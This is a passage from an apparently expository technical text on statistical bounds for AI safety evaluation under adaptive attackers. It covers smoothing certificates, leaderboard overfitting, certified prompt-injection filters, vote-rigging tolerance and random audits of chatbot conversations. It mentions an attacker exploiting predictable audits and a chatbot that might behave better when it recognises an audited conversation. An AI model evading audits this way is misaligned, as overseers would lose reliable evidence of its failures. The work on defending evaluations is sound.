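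### Why the attacker's learning doesn't matter

The binomial limit in step 3 requires independent votes with a constant probability. An adaptive attacker broke these conditions in the chatbot test but cannot influence them here, because the evaluator fixes the image before drawing the noise. The attacker may have chosen the image using knowledge of the network, the noise level and the result of every earlier vote. The next 100,000 noise patterns are still independent of everything the attacker knows, so the count is binomial.

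The calculation doesn't depend on which change the attacker chooses. Given a correct lower limit on the label's probability, the formula covers every change within the radius at once, so it doesn't rely on a sequence of attacks that the attacker could improve.

The noise has to be drawn after the attacker has chosen the image. If the evaluator reused one published set of noise patterns for every image, an attacker could look for an image on which those patterns happened to favour the wrong label, and the votes would no longer be a random sample for that image.

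A faulty random-number generator can invalidate the certificate even if the evaluator does everything in the right order. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, found that an attacker who compromises the generator can make smoothing overstate or understate robustness by a factor of up to 81. The randomness tests suggested by NIST, the US standards institute, didn't detect the attack. The votes can also look normal, so the evaluator has to protect the generator as well as count correctly.

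### From one image to a whole test set

Each smoothing certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false at the usual setting, and any claim about accuracy over many images has to account for this. Cohen and colleagues measure the share of test images that their procedure certifies with the correct label. They call this share the *approximate* certified accuracy because some of the certificates may be wrong.

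Let $a$ be the share of images in the population that the voting classifier labels correctly throughout the radius, and let $q$ be the probability that the procedure certifies a randomly drawn image with the correct label. The procedure may certify all of the truly robust images, and it certifies each of the others with probability at most $\alpha$. Hence $q \le a + \alpha(1-a)$, which gives

$$a \ge \frac{q-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

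The evaluator draws images independently, uses fresh noise for each, and calculates an ordinary binomial lower limit on $q$. Putting this limit into the formula gives a lower limit on $a$.

At a radius of 0.5, about 245 of the 500 ImageNet photographs that Cohen and colleagues used had correct certificates. If those photographs were a random sample, the 95% lower limit on $q$ would be 45.2%, and the correction for false certificates would lower it by only about 0.05 percentage points. The limit is nearly four points below the observed 49% because the sample is small, so an evaluator with more computing time should usually prioritize certifying more images over making each certificate more reliable. Picking the best noise level for each radius on the same images also introduces some selection bias, which this calculation leaves out.

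A stronger claim is that every certificate in the set is correct. This matters if an attacker can choose which image to use, since one false certificate may be enough. With 500 images and $\alpha = 0.001$, the chance of at least one false certificate could be as high as 39%. Setting $\alpha = 0.0001$ for each image reduces this chance to at most 5%, by the union bound, and lowers the radius for a unanimous vote only from 1.91 to 1.87.

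A sound checker that uses no random sampling makes no such errors. The only uncertainty in its bound comes from the choice of images.

### Certifying with fewer samples

The usual 100,000 votes per image are often unnecessary. With $\sigma = 1$, certifying a radius of 0.5 only requires showing that the label's probability is above 69.1%. At $\alpha = 0.001$, 19 unanimous votes are enough if the evaluator fixed that number beforehand. To stop whenever the answer is clear, the evaluator needs a confidence sequence.

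Voráček compared two methods with an earlier one that tries 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 votes in turn and divides the permitted error equally among these stages. The first uses the betting approach described earlier. The second calculates a new binomial interval only when the number of votes reaches a power of two, and allows the $k$-th interval an error probability of $\alpha/(k(k+1))$, so the allowances add up to at most $\alpha$ however long the test continues. The table gives the average number of votes needed to decide whether a small photograph could be certified at a given radius.

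| Radius | Earlier staged method | Intervals at powers of two | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 2 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

Confidence sequences also save votes when the evaluator wants a precise estimate of the label's probability. To get an interval narrower than one percentage point, the earlier method needed about 769,000 votes, while both confidence sequences needed about 200,000. These savings let an evaluator certify several times as many images in the same time, which tightens the claim about the whole population.

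Voráček's randomized version of the Clopper-Pearson limit makes less difference in the standard setting. It helps most when the vote is unanimous, because the ordinary limit can't rise above $\alpha^{1/n}$ even if the label's true probability is 1. Even then, with 100,000 votes and $\sigma = 0.5$, the typical random draw raises the radius only from 1.91 to 1.92. One draw in a thousand gives an infinite radius. This is allowed because it uses up exactly the permitted error probability, but a user who received that certificate would be unwise to rely on it.

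Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, estimates the probabilities of the two leading labels together instead of bounding each one separately. On small photographs, this raised certified accuracy from 77.4% to 78.0% at a radius of 0.5 and from 58.2% to 61.4% at 2.5. Liang also reports 53.8% at every radius from 3.0 to 4.5, where the older method certified nothing. This last result is hard to reconcile with the ceiling for unanimous votes. That ceiling applies to every valid method that doesn't add its own random draw, and the older method already comes close to it. The modest gains at smaller radii are more plausible but also need independent confirmation.

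### Text and tools

For images, it is reasonable to allow only changes within a small distance of the original, because people can hardly see the difference. Text has no agreed equivalent. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, while rewriting the whole request as a poem can preserve it.

Voráček notes that smoothing can defend language models against changes to some letters, words or tokens. A smoothing certificate might guarantee that a filter still blocks a harmful message after an attacker changes any three words, but it would not cover the same request rewritten as a poem. Checking every rewording is also impractical, since a 20-word message with five acceptable versions of each word would have about 95 trillion variants.

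Smoothing also needs a fixed set of labels to vote on. A filter that answers "block" or "allow" has one, but a chatbot can phrase the same answer in many ways. The evaluator could have a judge sort the replies into "reveals an address" and "doesn't", but the certificate would then depend on the judge and would apply only to a system that takes the same vote before it answers. Chen Feng of University College London, who worked on PROSAC, a certification method for image models, says in AIhub's *Provably safe certification for machine learning models under adversarial attacks* (2025) that the researchers want to build a similar framework for language models, which would have its own challenges.

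Even with a good measure of distance between texts, the guarantee would cover only altered versions of inputs drawn at random from some population, such as ordinary customer requests. Someone attacking a chatbot usually writes a message from scratch, and it need not be close to any ordinary request.

Tools present the same difficulty. In the tool-selection experiments, the attacker could insert only five tools into the catalogue but could give them any description, so no checker can try every possible description.

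An evaluator can answer some narrower questions about tools by testing every possible attack. Suppose an agent always makes the same choice when it sees the same text, and an attacker can only change the order in which five tools appear. The evaluator can test all 120 orders for each request and count the request as a success only if the agent chooses correctly every time. If 1,000 randomly drawn requests all pass, the agent's worst-case accuracy over the possible orders is at least 99.7%, with 95% confidence. The test takes 120,000 runs and covers any attacker who can only reorder the tools.

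## Attackers who see or alter the published results

A binomial bound from 1,000 randomly drawn requests is valid if the developer finished the system before seeing any results on those requests. If the developer uses the results to improve the system, and the evaluator tests the new version on the same requests, the next bound may be false even though every score is correct. Tuning an attack on the same requests causes the opposite error, because the attack may work better on them than on new ones, making the upper limit on accuracy too low.

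The supermartingale bounds don't help when the evaluator reuses the same items, because they limit only the average failure rate given the past. Earlier scores already contain information about how the next version will do on those items, and its score may be a poor predictor of how it will do on new ones.

### A useless filter that scores 60%

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 secret messages, each labelled as an attack or as harmless, and tells each developer what share their filter classifies correctly. One developer submits 100 filters that block or allow messages by meaningless rules, so each is right about half the time. By chance, their scores differ from 50% by an average of 1.3 percentage points. The developer reverses every filter that scored below 50% and combines all 100 by majority vote.

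Each filter now agrees with the secret labels on about 51.3% of the test messages. For $k$ filters and $n$ messages, the majority vote is right on a share of roughly

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)$$

of them, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With 100 filters this is 60%, and with 1,000 filters it is 79%. On new messages the vote is still right only half the time. The exact 95% lower limit for 600 correct answers out of 1,000 is about 57%, so the evaluator would certify a filter that is no better than a coin toss.

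The union bound would have been enough if the developer had picked the best of the 100 filters. That filter would score about 54%, and its limit, corrected for 100 candidates, would fall below 50%. But the majority vote wasn't one of the original filters. It depends on all 100 scores, and counting it as a 101st candidate lowers its limit only to about 55%.

Blum and Hardt (2015) note in *The Ladder* that the possible error on ordinary leaderboards grows with the square root of the number of submissions, as it does in this example while $k$ is much smaller than $n$. The safest remedy is to draw new messages for every test, but someone has to write and label them. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, calculates the public scores from one part of the test items and the final ranking from the rest. This protects the final ranking but leaves the public scores exposed. To slow the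 damage, Kaggle also limits how often participants can submit and how precisely it reports their scores.

### Limiting what each answer reveals

How far a developer can overfit depends on how much feedback the evaluator gives. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show this by counting the possible answers. If the evaluator gives $b$ yes-or-no answers, there are at most $2^b$ sequences of answers, so a developer with a fixed strategy can end up with at most $2^b$ different filters. The strategy determines this list before the evaluator draws the messages, and the union bound therefore applies to it. Combined with Hoeffding's inequality, it implies that, with 95% confidence, the final filter's true accuracy is below its test score by at most

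$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20 + b\ln 2}{2n}} .$$

For 1,000 messages, this margin is 3.9 percentage points with no feedback and 19 points after 100 yes-or-no answers. After 100 exact scores, each with 1,001 possible values, it is 59 points, which makes the limit useless.

Feedback does less harm if most of it is predictable. Suppose the evaluator says only whether a filter's score on the secret messages is close to its score on the developer's own training messages, and stops answering after the fifth "no". Over 100 questions, there are about 79 million possible sequences of answers instead of about $10^{30}$, and the margin falls from 19 points to 10. Dwork and colleagues base their SparseValidate algorithm on this idea.

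Their other algorithm, Thresholdout, also adds random noise. The developer can study the training messages freely but can query the secret ones, called the *holdout set*, only through the algorithm. For each query, Thresholdout compares the filter's average scores on the two sets. If the averages are close, the developer learns only that. If they are far apart, the filter has overfitted the training messages, and the developer receives a noisy figure.

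The noise hides the small deviations that the developer of the useless filters exploited. If the evaluator adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 points to every score, the developer often reverses the wrong filters, and the majority vote of 100 filters scores about 53% instead of 60%. The developer would need about 1,100 filters to get back to 60%. However, honest developers also receive scores that are typically several points off.

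Thresholdout's guarantee comes from *differential privacy*, a property of algorithms whose output hardly depends on any single record in the data. A sequence of differentially private answers also has this property, although the protection weakens as answers accumulate. With $n$ holdout items, Dwork and colleagues show that Thresholdout can answer a number of queries that grows exponentially with $n$, as long as the number of overfitted ones grows no faster than $n^2$. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a similar method for a wider range of hypotheses, describes this quadratic budget as a limitation. The $n^2$ limit is only a rate of growth, so an evaluator with 1,000 items can't assume that a million overfitted queries would be safe.

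Dwork and colleagues cite proofs by Hardt and Ullman and by Steinke and Ullman that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can answer every query accurately when an adversary who knows the population behind the data asks more than about $n^2$ of them. Slower algorithms can answer exponentially many. The quadratic budget is the relevant one for a hostile developer, who can make every query an overfitted one.

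### The Ladder

A leaderboard only has to show the best result so far, so it doesn't need to give every submission an accurate score. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, uses this. The evaluator chooses a step size $\eta$ and compares the error rate of each new submission with the best one on display. If the new error rate is lower by more than $\eta$, the evaluator rounds it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and displays it. Otherwise the displayed error rate stays the same and the participant learns nothing more.

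If the step size is 1 percentage point and the displayed error rate is 20%, a submission with an error rate of 19.5% doesn't change the display, while one with 18.7% changes it to 19%. In the example of the useless filters, suppose the first one has a displayed error rate of 50% and the step size is 5 points. Each later filter then has less than a 0.1% chance of changing the display, so the developer can't tell which ones to reverse.

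The proof counts histories, as before. Each change lowers the displayed error rate by at least $\eta$, so there can be only about $1/\eta$ changes, and a history is fully described by when they happened and what the new figures were. By the union bound and Hoeffding's inequality, after $t$ submissions the displayed rate is within $\varepsilon + \eta$ of the true error rate of the best submission, except with probability at most

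$$\exp\left(-2\varepsilon^2 n + \left(\tfrac{1}{\eta}+2\right)\ln\tfrac{4t}{\eta} + 1\right).$$

With 100,000 test items and 1,000 submissions, the best choice of $\eta$ guarantees an error of at most about 7.5 points at 95% confidence. With a million submissions, the bound rises only to about 8.8 points. With 10,000 items and 1,000 submissions, it is about 16 points, so the theorem allows many submissions but requires a very large test set.

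In general, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ for $k$ submissions. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of $\sqrt{\ln(k)/n}$, even if the participants fix all their submissions in advance. The Ladder avoids the $n^2$ barrier because it doesn't estimate the accuracy of submissions that fail to improve on the best so far.

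Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size and shows a new score only if the improvement is statistically significant. Under an attack designed to inflate scores, Kaggle's method rapidly became less accurate as submissions accumulated, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. On the submissions from a real Kaggle competition, the differences between the two methods' leaderboards weren't statistically significant. Participants in that competition had overfitted little, so the choice of method mattered mainly when someone deliberately attacked the leaderboard.

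If the evaluator runs a separate Ladder for each participant, someone with several accounts can collect more feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that keeping the error below $\varepsilon$ takes a number of test items roughly proportional to $M/\varepsilon^3$, where $M$ is the number of accounts, so an attacker with ten accounts forces the evaluator to use about ten times as many items. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead, so that the evaluator doesn't need to know who owns which account.

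### Certified instructions for a filter

In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) combine a reusable holdout with the exact binomial bound. Their filter is a general-purpose language model with written instructions to answer BLOCK or ALLOW. They look for instructions that let through as many harmless messages as possible while missing at most a chosen share of attacks, such as 10%.

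The first procedure, CPS, writes 20 sets of instructions using only training messages, then tests them on separate certification messages. It computes a Clopper-Pearson upper limit on each set's miss rate with an error probability of 0.5%, which gives 90% confidence for all 20 together. Deepset, a collection of prompt injections, provided 149 attacks for certification. A filter could miss at most 5 of them, or 3.4%, and still be certified as having a miss rate of at most 10%. CPS found no instructions that met this standard with either of the two language models tested.

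The second procedure, CRISP, uses the certification results to write better instructions. This makes the list of candidates depend on the certification messages, so a correction for a fixed list isn't enough. CRISP therefore gets its results through a reusable holdout called Guess-and-Check, which works as follows:

1. It calculates an upper limit on the miss rate from the training messages. If this limit is above the target, it rejects the instructions without using the certification messages.
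2. Otherwise it calculates a limit from the certification messages. If the training limit is higher, it releases the training limit, which reveals only that the check succeeded.
3. If the check fails, it releases a rounded result from the certification messages and uses up part of its budget.

Every check reduces the error probability available for later ones, and a failed check reduces it much more because it creates many more possible histories. After ten successful checks, the formula allows the next limit an error probability of about 0.03%. If one of the ten had failed and released a figure rounded down to the nearest 5 points, the next limit would be allowed only about 0.00004%. With 903 attacks for certification, as in the BIPIA data on injected instructions, that failure would lower the number of misses compatible with a 10% limit from about 60 to about 48. The search has to stop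 when the budget runs out.

Jawad and colleagues tested both procedures in 12 prompt-injection settings. CPS certified nothing in four of them, while CRISP certified instructions in all 12. Every certified filter met its target on a separate set of test messages. But CRISP's flexibility sometimes led to a filter that blocked many more harmless messages. With GPT-4o mini on BIPIA and a 10% target, its filter let through only 58% of harmless messages, compared with 84% for CPS. The researchers also reran CRISP on 50 random divisions of the BIPIA data with a 20% target. It certified instructions in 49 cases, all of which met the target on the test messages. The average miss rate was 9%, so the limits were quite conservative.

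The guarantee assumes that future attacks are random draws from the same population as the certification messages, and Jawad and colleagues state that it doesn't cover adaptive adversaries. The holdout budget therefore protects the limit from the program that rewrites the instructions, but not from someone who rewords an attack until the filter allows it.

A separate test used 30 attacks, with up to 100 variants of each. Filters from two ordinary prompt optimizers let through at least one variant of about 80% of the attacks, while CRISP's filter with the 10% target did so for at most 7%. This is encouraging, but 7% of 30 is only two attacks. If the 30 were a random sample, the exact 95% upper limit on the miss rate would be about 20%, so the test can't confirm a miss rate of 10% or less, even against this fixed set of variants.

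### Votes that an attacker forges or changes

A holdout budget limits what an attacker learns from the results but assumes that the results are genuine. An attacker can fake results on a public leaderboard based on users' votes, such as Chatbot Arena. Khosravi and Huo cite simulations in which 381 rigged votes moved a low-ranked model up four places.

They propose publishing each ranking claim with the number of corrupted votes it can withstand, called its *corruption tolerance*. A claim might then read "model A is better than model B, unless more than 118 of the votes are corrupt". The evaluator has at most a 5% chance of ever making a false claim of this kind about the pair, even if the attacker sees every published figure and corrupts any number of votes.

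The tolerance is calculated from a betting game in which a gambler starts with one dollar and bets on A in every comparison. For a bet of size $\lambda$, a win multiplies the gambler's wealth by $1+\lambda/2$, a loss multiplies it by $1-\lambda/2$, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If A is never favoured and the votes are genuine, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. Because the bet size is capped, each corrupted vote can add only a limited amount of false evidence.

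Suppose A wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons and loses 400, and the bet is 0.1. The logarithm of the gambler's wealth is

$$600\ln 1.05 + 400\ln 0.95 = 8.76,$$

which is 5.76 more than the $\ln 20 = 3.00$ needed for genuine votes. A forged win adds at most $\ln 1.05 = 0.0488$ to the logarithm. Changing a loss into a win adds at most $\ln(1.05/0.95) = 0.1001$, because it also removes the effect of the loss. The claim therefore withstands

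$$\frac{5.76}{0.0488} \approx 118 \text{ forged votes} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{5.76}{0.1001} \approx 57 \text{ changed votes},$$

rounding down. An attacker would need 200 forged wins to account for A's whole lead over B. The tolerance is lower because part of the lead may be due to chance.

Like the earlier betting wealth, this one shows only that A was favoured in at least one comparison. If A's chance of winning is the same in every comparison, this means A is better. The exponential process for the average also gives tolerances of 118 and 57 in this example.

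The bet that withstands the most corruption is smaller than the bet that makes the gambler richest, because a larger bet increases the effect of each corrupted vote.

| Bet | Wealth after 600 wins and 400 losses | Forged votes withstood | Changed votes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.68 dollars | not certified | not certified |
| 0.1 | about 6,350 dollars | 118 | 57 |
| 0.2 | about 3.4 million dollars | 126 | 60 |
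| 0.4 | about 560 million dollars | 94 | 42 |

Smaller bets eventually withstand more corruption but need more votes before they can certify anything. Khosravi and Huo therefore run their 14 bets side by side. Before averaging, they reduce each gambler's wealth for every corrupted vote, by an amount specific to that gambler. If A keeps winning 60% of comparisons and none are tied, another 1,000 votes eventually let the claim withstand nearly 200 more forged votes or nearly 100 more changed votes. Khosravi and Huo prove that no valid method can do substantially better.

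Changed votes need a larger correction than forged votes if the attacker can choose which ones to change. Suppose the two models are equally good and an attacker turns A's first 20 losses into wins. Those losses would have been mixed with about 20 genuine wins, so changing 20 votes makes the record start with about 40 wins in a row. In simulations of this attack, the correction for forged votes led to a false claim 94% of the time, while the correction for changed votes kept that rate within 5%. A developer who trains a model on a benchmark's test items can also choose which results to change, so benchmark claims need the larger correction too.

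### Why a limit per vote misses a burst

Earlier robust tests assume a limit on how far an attacker can shift the probability of each result. If an attacker forges 20 of 5,000 votes, for example, the evaluator might assume that this raises model A's chance of winning each comparison by at most 0.4 percentage points. That assumption is reasonable if the forged votes are scattered at random, but not if all 20 arrive together. During the burst, A's chance of winning is 100%, when it would be 50% against an equally good model.

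Allowing for a vote that is certainly forged would require a limit of at least 50 percentage points per vote. But corruption alone could then explain any chance of winning, from 0% to 100%. Khosravi and Huo prove that a test with this limit has no useful power, since even 1,000 wins in a row would be consistent with two equally good models.

In simulations of bursts, a test with a limit per vote, set according to the true number of forged votes, made a false claim in 27% of runs with a burst of 20 votes and in every run with 40 or more. Ordinary betting did no better, because 32 forged wins with a bet of 0.2 turn one dollar into 21. The error rate of the certificate for forged votes stayed at or below 4.8%.

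### Results on Chatbot Arena

Khosravi and Huo also replayed attacks using real votes from Chatbot Arena. They resampled the votes for each of three pairs of closely matched models while an attacker promoted the slightly weaker model. The table shows how often each method certified the weaker model as better, averaged over the three pairs.

| Method | No attack | 100 forged votes in a burst | 400 forged votes in a burst | 100 changed votes |
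|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook 95% interval, recalculated repeatedly | 7% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary betting | 0% | 22% | 99% | 100% |
| Limit per vote | 1% | 13% | 28% | 100% |
| Tolerance for forged votes | 0% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Tolerance for changed votes | 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The full data contain 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. For clearly separated models, the claims withstand up to about 2,000 forged votes. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 57.7% against the smaller Llama 3 8B over 14,858 votes, counting ties as half a win. The claim that it is better withstands 2,056 forged or 1,009 changed votes. GPT-4 Turbo scored 50.5% against Claude 3 Opus over 6,470 votes, and the method couldn't certify either as better, even assuming every vote was genuine.

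Certifying a whole leaderboard is harder because the error probability has to cover every pair at once. Using the last 120 days of votes, Khosravi and Huo certified 613 of the 16,512 possible claims that one model is better than another, although most pairs of models had not been compared directly in that period. The claim that GPT-4o is better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet withstands 53 forged votes when tested alone, but the method can't certify it when all the claims are tested together.

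The order of the top two models could not be certified on any of five benchmarks for frontier models, including GPQA and SWE-bench Verified, when the rankings of all pairs had to be correct at once. No ranking claim within a top five withstood more than 7 altered test items. Small differences at the top of these rankings therefore warrant caution, even when nobody has cheated.

One person may control many accounts, so a tolerance of 2,000 votes isn't a tolerance of 2,000 attackers. Khosravi and Huo advise reading the tolerance alongside the cost of creating an account. An attacker can also use fake votes to hide a true ranking. About 1,990 forged losses would remove the certificate for Llama 3 70B over Llama 3 8B. The method doesn't cover an attacker who suppresses genuine votes.

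### Rankings and failure counts

These claims concern which of two models does better in comparisons, not worst-case accuracy. A model could win 60% of its comparisons and still comply with every harmful request written as a poem. Even if the comparisons measured resistance to attacks, the better of two models might fail half the time.

An evaluator can allow for tampering more simply when the claim is about a failure rate. Suppose the chatbot's 1,000 trials were i.i.d. and the log shows 3 failures, but someone may have relabelled other failures as successes. If that person changed at most two results, the true count was at most 5, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.77% to 1.05%. If they changed at most seven, the limit rises to 1.69%. The evaluator can publish all these conditional limits together at 95% confidence, because they all hold whenever the limit computed from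 the true count holds.

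## Bounding failures while the system is in use

Suppose the chatbot passes its test, nobody has tampered with the results, and the company releases it. The 0.77% limit on its failure rate still applies after release only if later attacks resemble those in the test library and the chatbot stays the same. The test results can't confirm either condition, because both concern what happens after the test. Singh (2026) argues in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that testing which ends at approval cannot by itself bound later failures if behaviour can change afterwards.

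The company can avoid these assumptions by collecting evidence during use. The simplest way is to check a random sample of real conversations.

### Random audits

The company records every conversation. When one ends, a computer tosses a coin that lands heads with probability $\pi$, and if it does, an expert reads the conversation and decides whether the chatbot revealed an address. If there have been $D$ failures, the chance that all of them escaped checking is $(1-\pi)^D$. This falls below 5% once $D$ exceeds a certain number, so if the audits have found nothing, then with 95% confidence

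$$D \le \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\pi)} .$$

For $\pi = 1\%$ the right-hand side is 298.07, so there were at most 298 failures.

| Share of conversations checked | Limit on failures if audits find none | Checks per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,994 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 298 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 58 | 50,000 |
| 10% | 28 | 100,000 |

The limit applies to the number of failures that actually happened, whatever the number of conversations. A total of 298 failures is 0.03% of a million conversations but 3% of 10,000. These percentages match the rule of three, since the company would check about 10,000 conversations in the first case and 100 in the second. A clean audit is about as informative as a clean test with the same number of trials, but it describes the real users and attackers.

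The calculation so far treats $D$ as fixed in advance. An adaptive attacker may see the result of every audit before starting the next conversation, so the proof needs a gambler again. The gambler starts with one dollar. Each failure that escapes checking multiplies the gambler's wealth by $1/(1-\pi)$, a failure that an expert checks reduces it to zero, and conversations without a failure leave it unchanged. Whatever the attacker has learned, the expected multiplier at a failure is

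$$(1-\pi)\times\frac{1}{1-\pi} + \pi\times 0 = 1 .$$

By Ville's inequality, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. As long as the audits have found nothing, it equals $(1-\pi)^{-D}$, which passes 20 at the 299th failure if $\pi$ is 1%. The limit of 298 failures therefore holds after all conversations simultaneously with 95% confidence, even if the company updates the chatbot or attackers switch to new methods. No test can rule out an attack that nobody tried, but an attack does harm only when someone uses it, and the audit then has the usual chance of catching it.

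A company that commits to shutting the chatbot down at the first failure it finds can state a limit before release. With at least 95% probability, there will be no more than 299 failures, including the one that triggers the shutdown. If experts take a day to read a conversation, the company has to add to this limit the failures that occur while it waits.

### After the first discovery

If the company carries on after finding a failure, it needs a different limit, because recalculating the binomial limit after each discovery would again give an attacker several chances to stop at the right moment. The exponential process solves this problem too. Let $F$ be the number of failures found so far. Each failure changes $e^{-\lambda F}$ by a factor whose expected value is $1-\pi(1-e^{-\lambda})$, so dividing by this value at every failure gives a martingale. With 95% confidence, at all times,

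$$D \le \frac{\lambda F + \ln 20}{-\ln\left(1-\pi(1-e^{-\lambda})\right)} .$$

With $\pi = 1\%$ and $\lambda = 1$, chosen before the audits begin, the limit is 472 failures if the audits have found none, 630 if they have found one and 945 if they have found three. A company that wants to keep operating after an audit finds a failure therefore starts with a higher limit, 472 instead of 298.

### What the audit depends on

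The computer must wait until a conversation has ended before deciding at random whether to audit it, and nobody must be able to predict the decision. An attacker who knew which conversations would be audited could attack only in the others, and the audits would never find anything. A chatbot that could recognise an audited conversation might also behave better in it. The log must be complete and impossible to alter, because a conversation missing from it can't be selected for audit.

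The expert must also recognise a failure. If experts catch each failure they read with probability at least 80%, whatever has happened before, the effective rate of checking falls from 1% to 0.8% and the limit rises from 298 to 372. An average of 80% isn't enough, because if experts never notice addresses hidden in a coded message, an attacker can use that method without limit. The bound then covers only the other failures.

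### Sampling from a stream that an attacker controls

In *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019) study audits of this kind as a game. In each round, the adversary submits an item, the sampler decides at random whether to keep it, and the adversary sees the decision before choosing the next item. The adversary tries to make the sample unrepresentative of the whole stream.

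The usual proof for random samples fails here because it requires the number of items of each kind to be fixed in advance. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev track the difference between the share of failures in the stream and the sample's estimate of it. With $n$ items and sampling probability $\pi$, each failure raises the true share by $1/n$ and, if the sampler keeps it, raises the estimate by $1/(n\pi)$. The expected change in the difference is zero, so the difference is a martingale. Its steps are usually small but occasionally large, so Ben-Eliezer and Yogev use a variance-dependent inequality, which is much tighter here than Azuma–Hoeffding.

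Their theory adds a way to estimate many shares at once, such as the share of conversations in each of 1,000 categories. It also covers *reservoir sampling*, which keeps a fixed number of items from a stream of any length. When item $i$ arrives, a reservoir of size $m$ keeps it with probability $m/i$ and discards a random earlier item to make room. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) gives the same result for reservoir sampling and notes that sampling by separate coin tosses makes the sample size random. A company that can check only 3,000 conversations but doesn't know how many to expect could therefore use a reservoir, although it would have to wait until the last conversation has arrived to check the final sample.

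For $K$ categories, every estimated share is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\ln K + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right).$$

At 95% confidence and a margin of 5 percentage points, the formula requires about 3,000 items for one category and 8,500 for 1,000 categories. It is poorly suited to rare failures, because a margin of 0.03 percentage points would require about 82 million items, whereas the simple audit gives the same limit after 10,000 checks without a failure.

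The company has to choose the categories before seeing the sample. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev show why with an attack in which every item is a number between 0 and 1. The adversary starts with 0.5 and halves the range after each number, continuing in the upper half if the sampler keeps the number and in the lower half if it doesn't. Every new number is then larger than all the numbers kept so far and smaller than all those not kept, so the sample contains exactly the smallest numbers in the stream. The category "numbers up to the largest one sampled" makes up 100% of the sample but perhaps 1% of the stream.

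Ben-Eliezer and Yogev regard this attack as theoretical, because each halving needs another binary digit. It is less far-fetched with text, since a message of 2,000 letters and spaces can hold about 9,500 binary digits. The attack can't distort the count of failures, because the company defined beforehand what counts as a failure. But a company that searches the sample for patterns and reports, say, that customers under a certain age are never affected must include in $K$ every pattern it might have reported.

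### Adjusting a threshold after every error

Audits measure failures but don't prevent them. A company can also make its system more cautious after each error and less cautious after each success. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) uses this idea to control how often predictions are wrong.

Their method gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. For example, it might predict an interval for tomorrow's value, and a miss occurs if the value falls outside it. Ordinary conformal prediction sets the interval's width from past errors. For a target miss rate $\alpha$ of 10%, it makes the interval just wide enough to have covered 90% of past values. This works if past and future data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but an attacker or a changing market can violate that condition.

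Gibbs and Candès replace the fixed $\alpha$ with a working level $\alpha_t$ and update it after every prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and their step size $\gamma = 0.005$, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005, which narrows it. Nine hits thus cancel one miss.

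The level can't drift far. If it falls below 0, the method predicts every possible value and can't miss. If it rises above 1, the method predicts nothing and is certain to miss. The level therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Since its total change over $T$ rounds is $\gamma$ times the difference between $\alpha T$ and the number of misses, that difference is bounded too:

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

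With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the right-hand side is $181/T$. After 1,000 rounds the miss rate may be from 0 to 28.1%, but after 10,000 it must be between 8.2% and 11.8%. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) notes that the guarantee holds with certainty for every sequence, including one picked by an adversary.

Gibbs and Candès tried the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks and found it performed well on all of them. They show results for four stocks on which a fixed level clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. On these four, the adaptive method's coverage over 500-day windows varied no more than the coverage of independent predictions that each had a 10% chance of missing.

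A company could use the same update for the chatbot. Suppose a filter gives each reply a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and the company releases replies that score at or below a threshold. The threshold falls by $\gamma(1-\alpha)$ after a released reply that reveals an address, and rises by $\gamma\alpha$ after any other conversation. Once the threshold is below 0, the filter blocks every reply, so the threshold can only rise. With a target failure rate $\alpha$ of 0.1%, a starting threshold of 0.5 and $\gamma = 0.005$, there can be at most $0.001\,T + 101$ failures in $T$ conversations, or 201 in 100,000.

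This requires the company to find out after every released reply whether it was a failure. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) handles partial feedback by treating the choice of prediction set as a repeated gamble. The long-run miss rate is at most the target if the learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, which some algorithms achieve with high probability against an adaptive adversary.

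### What a good average can hide

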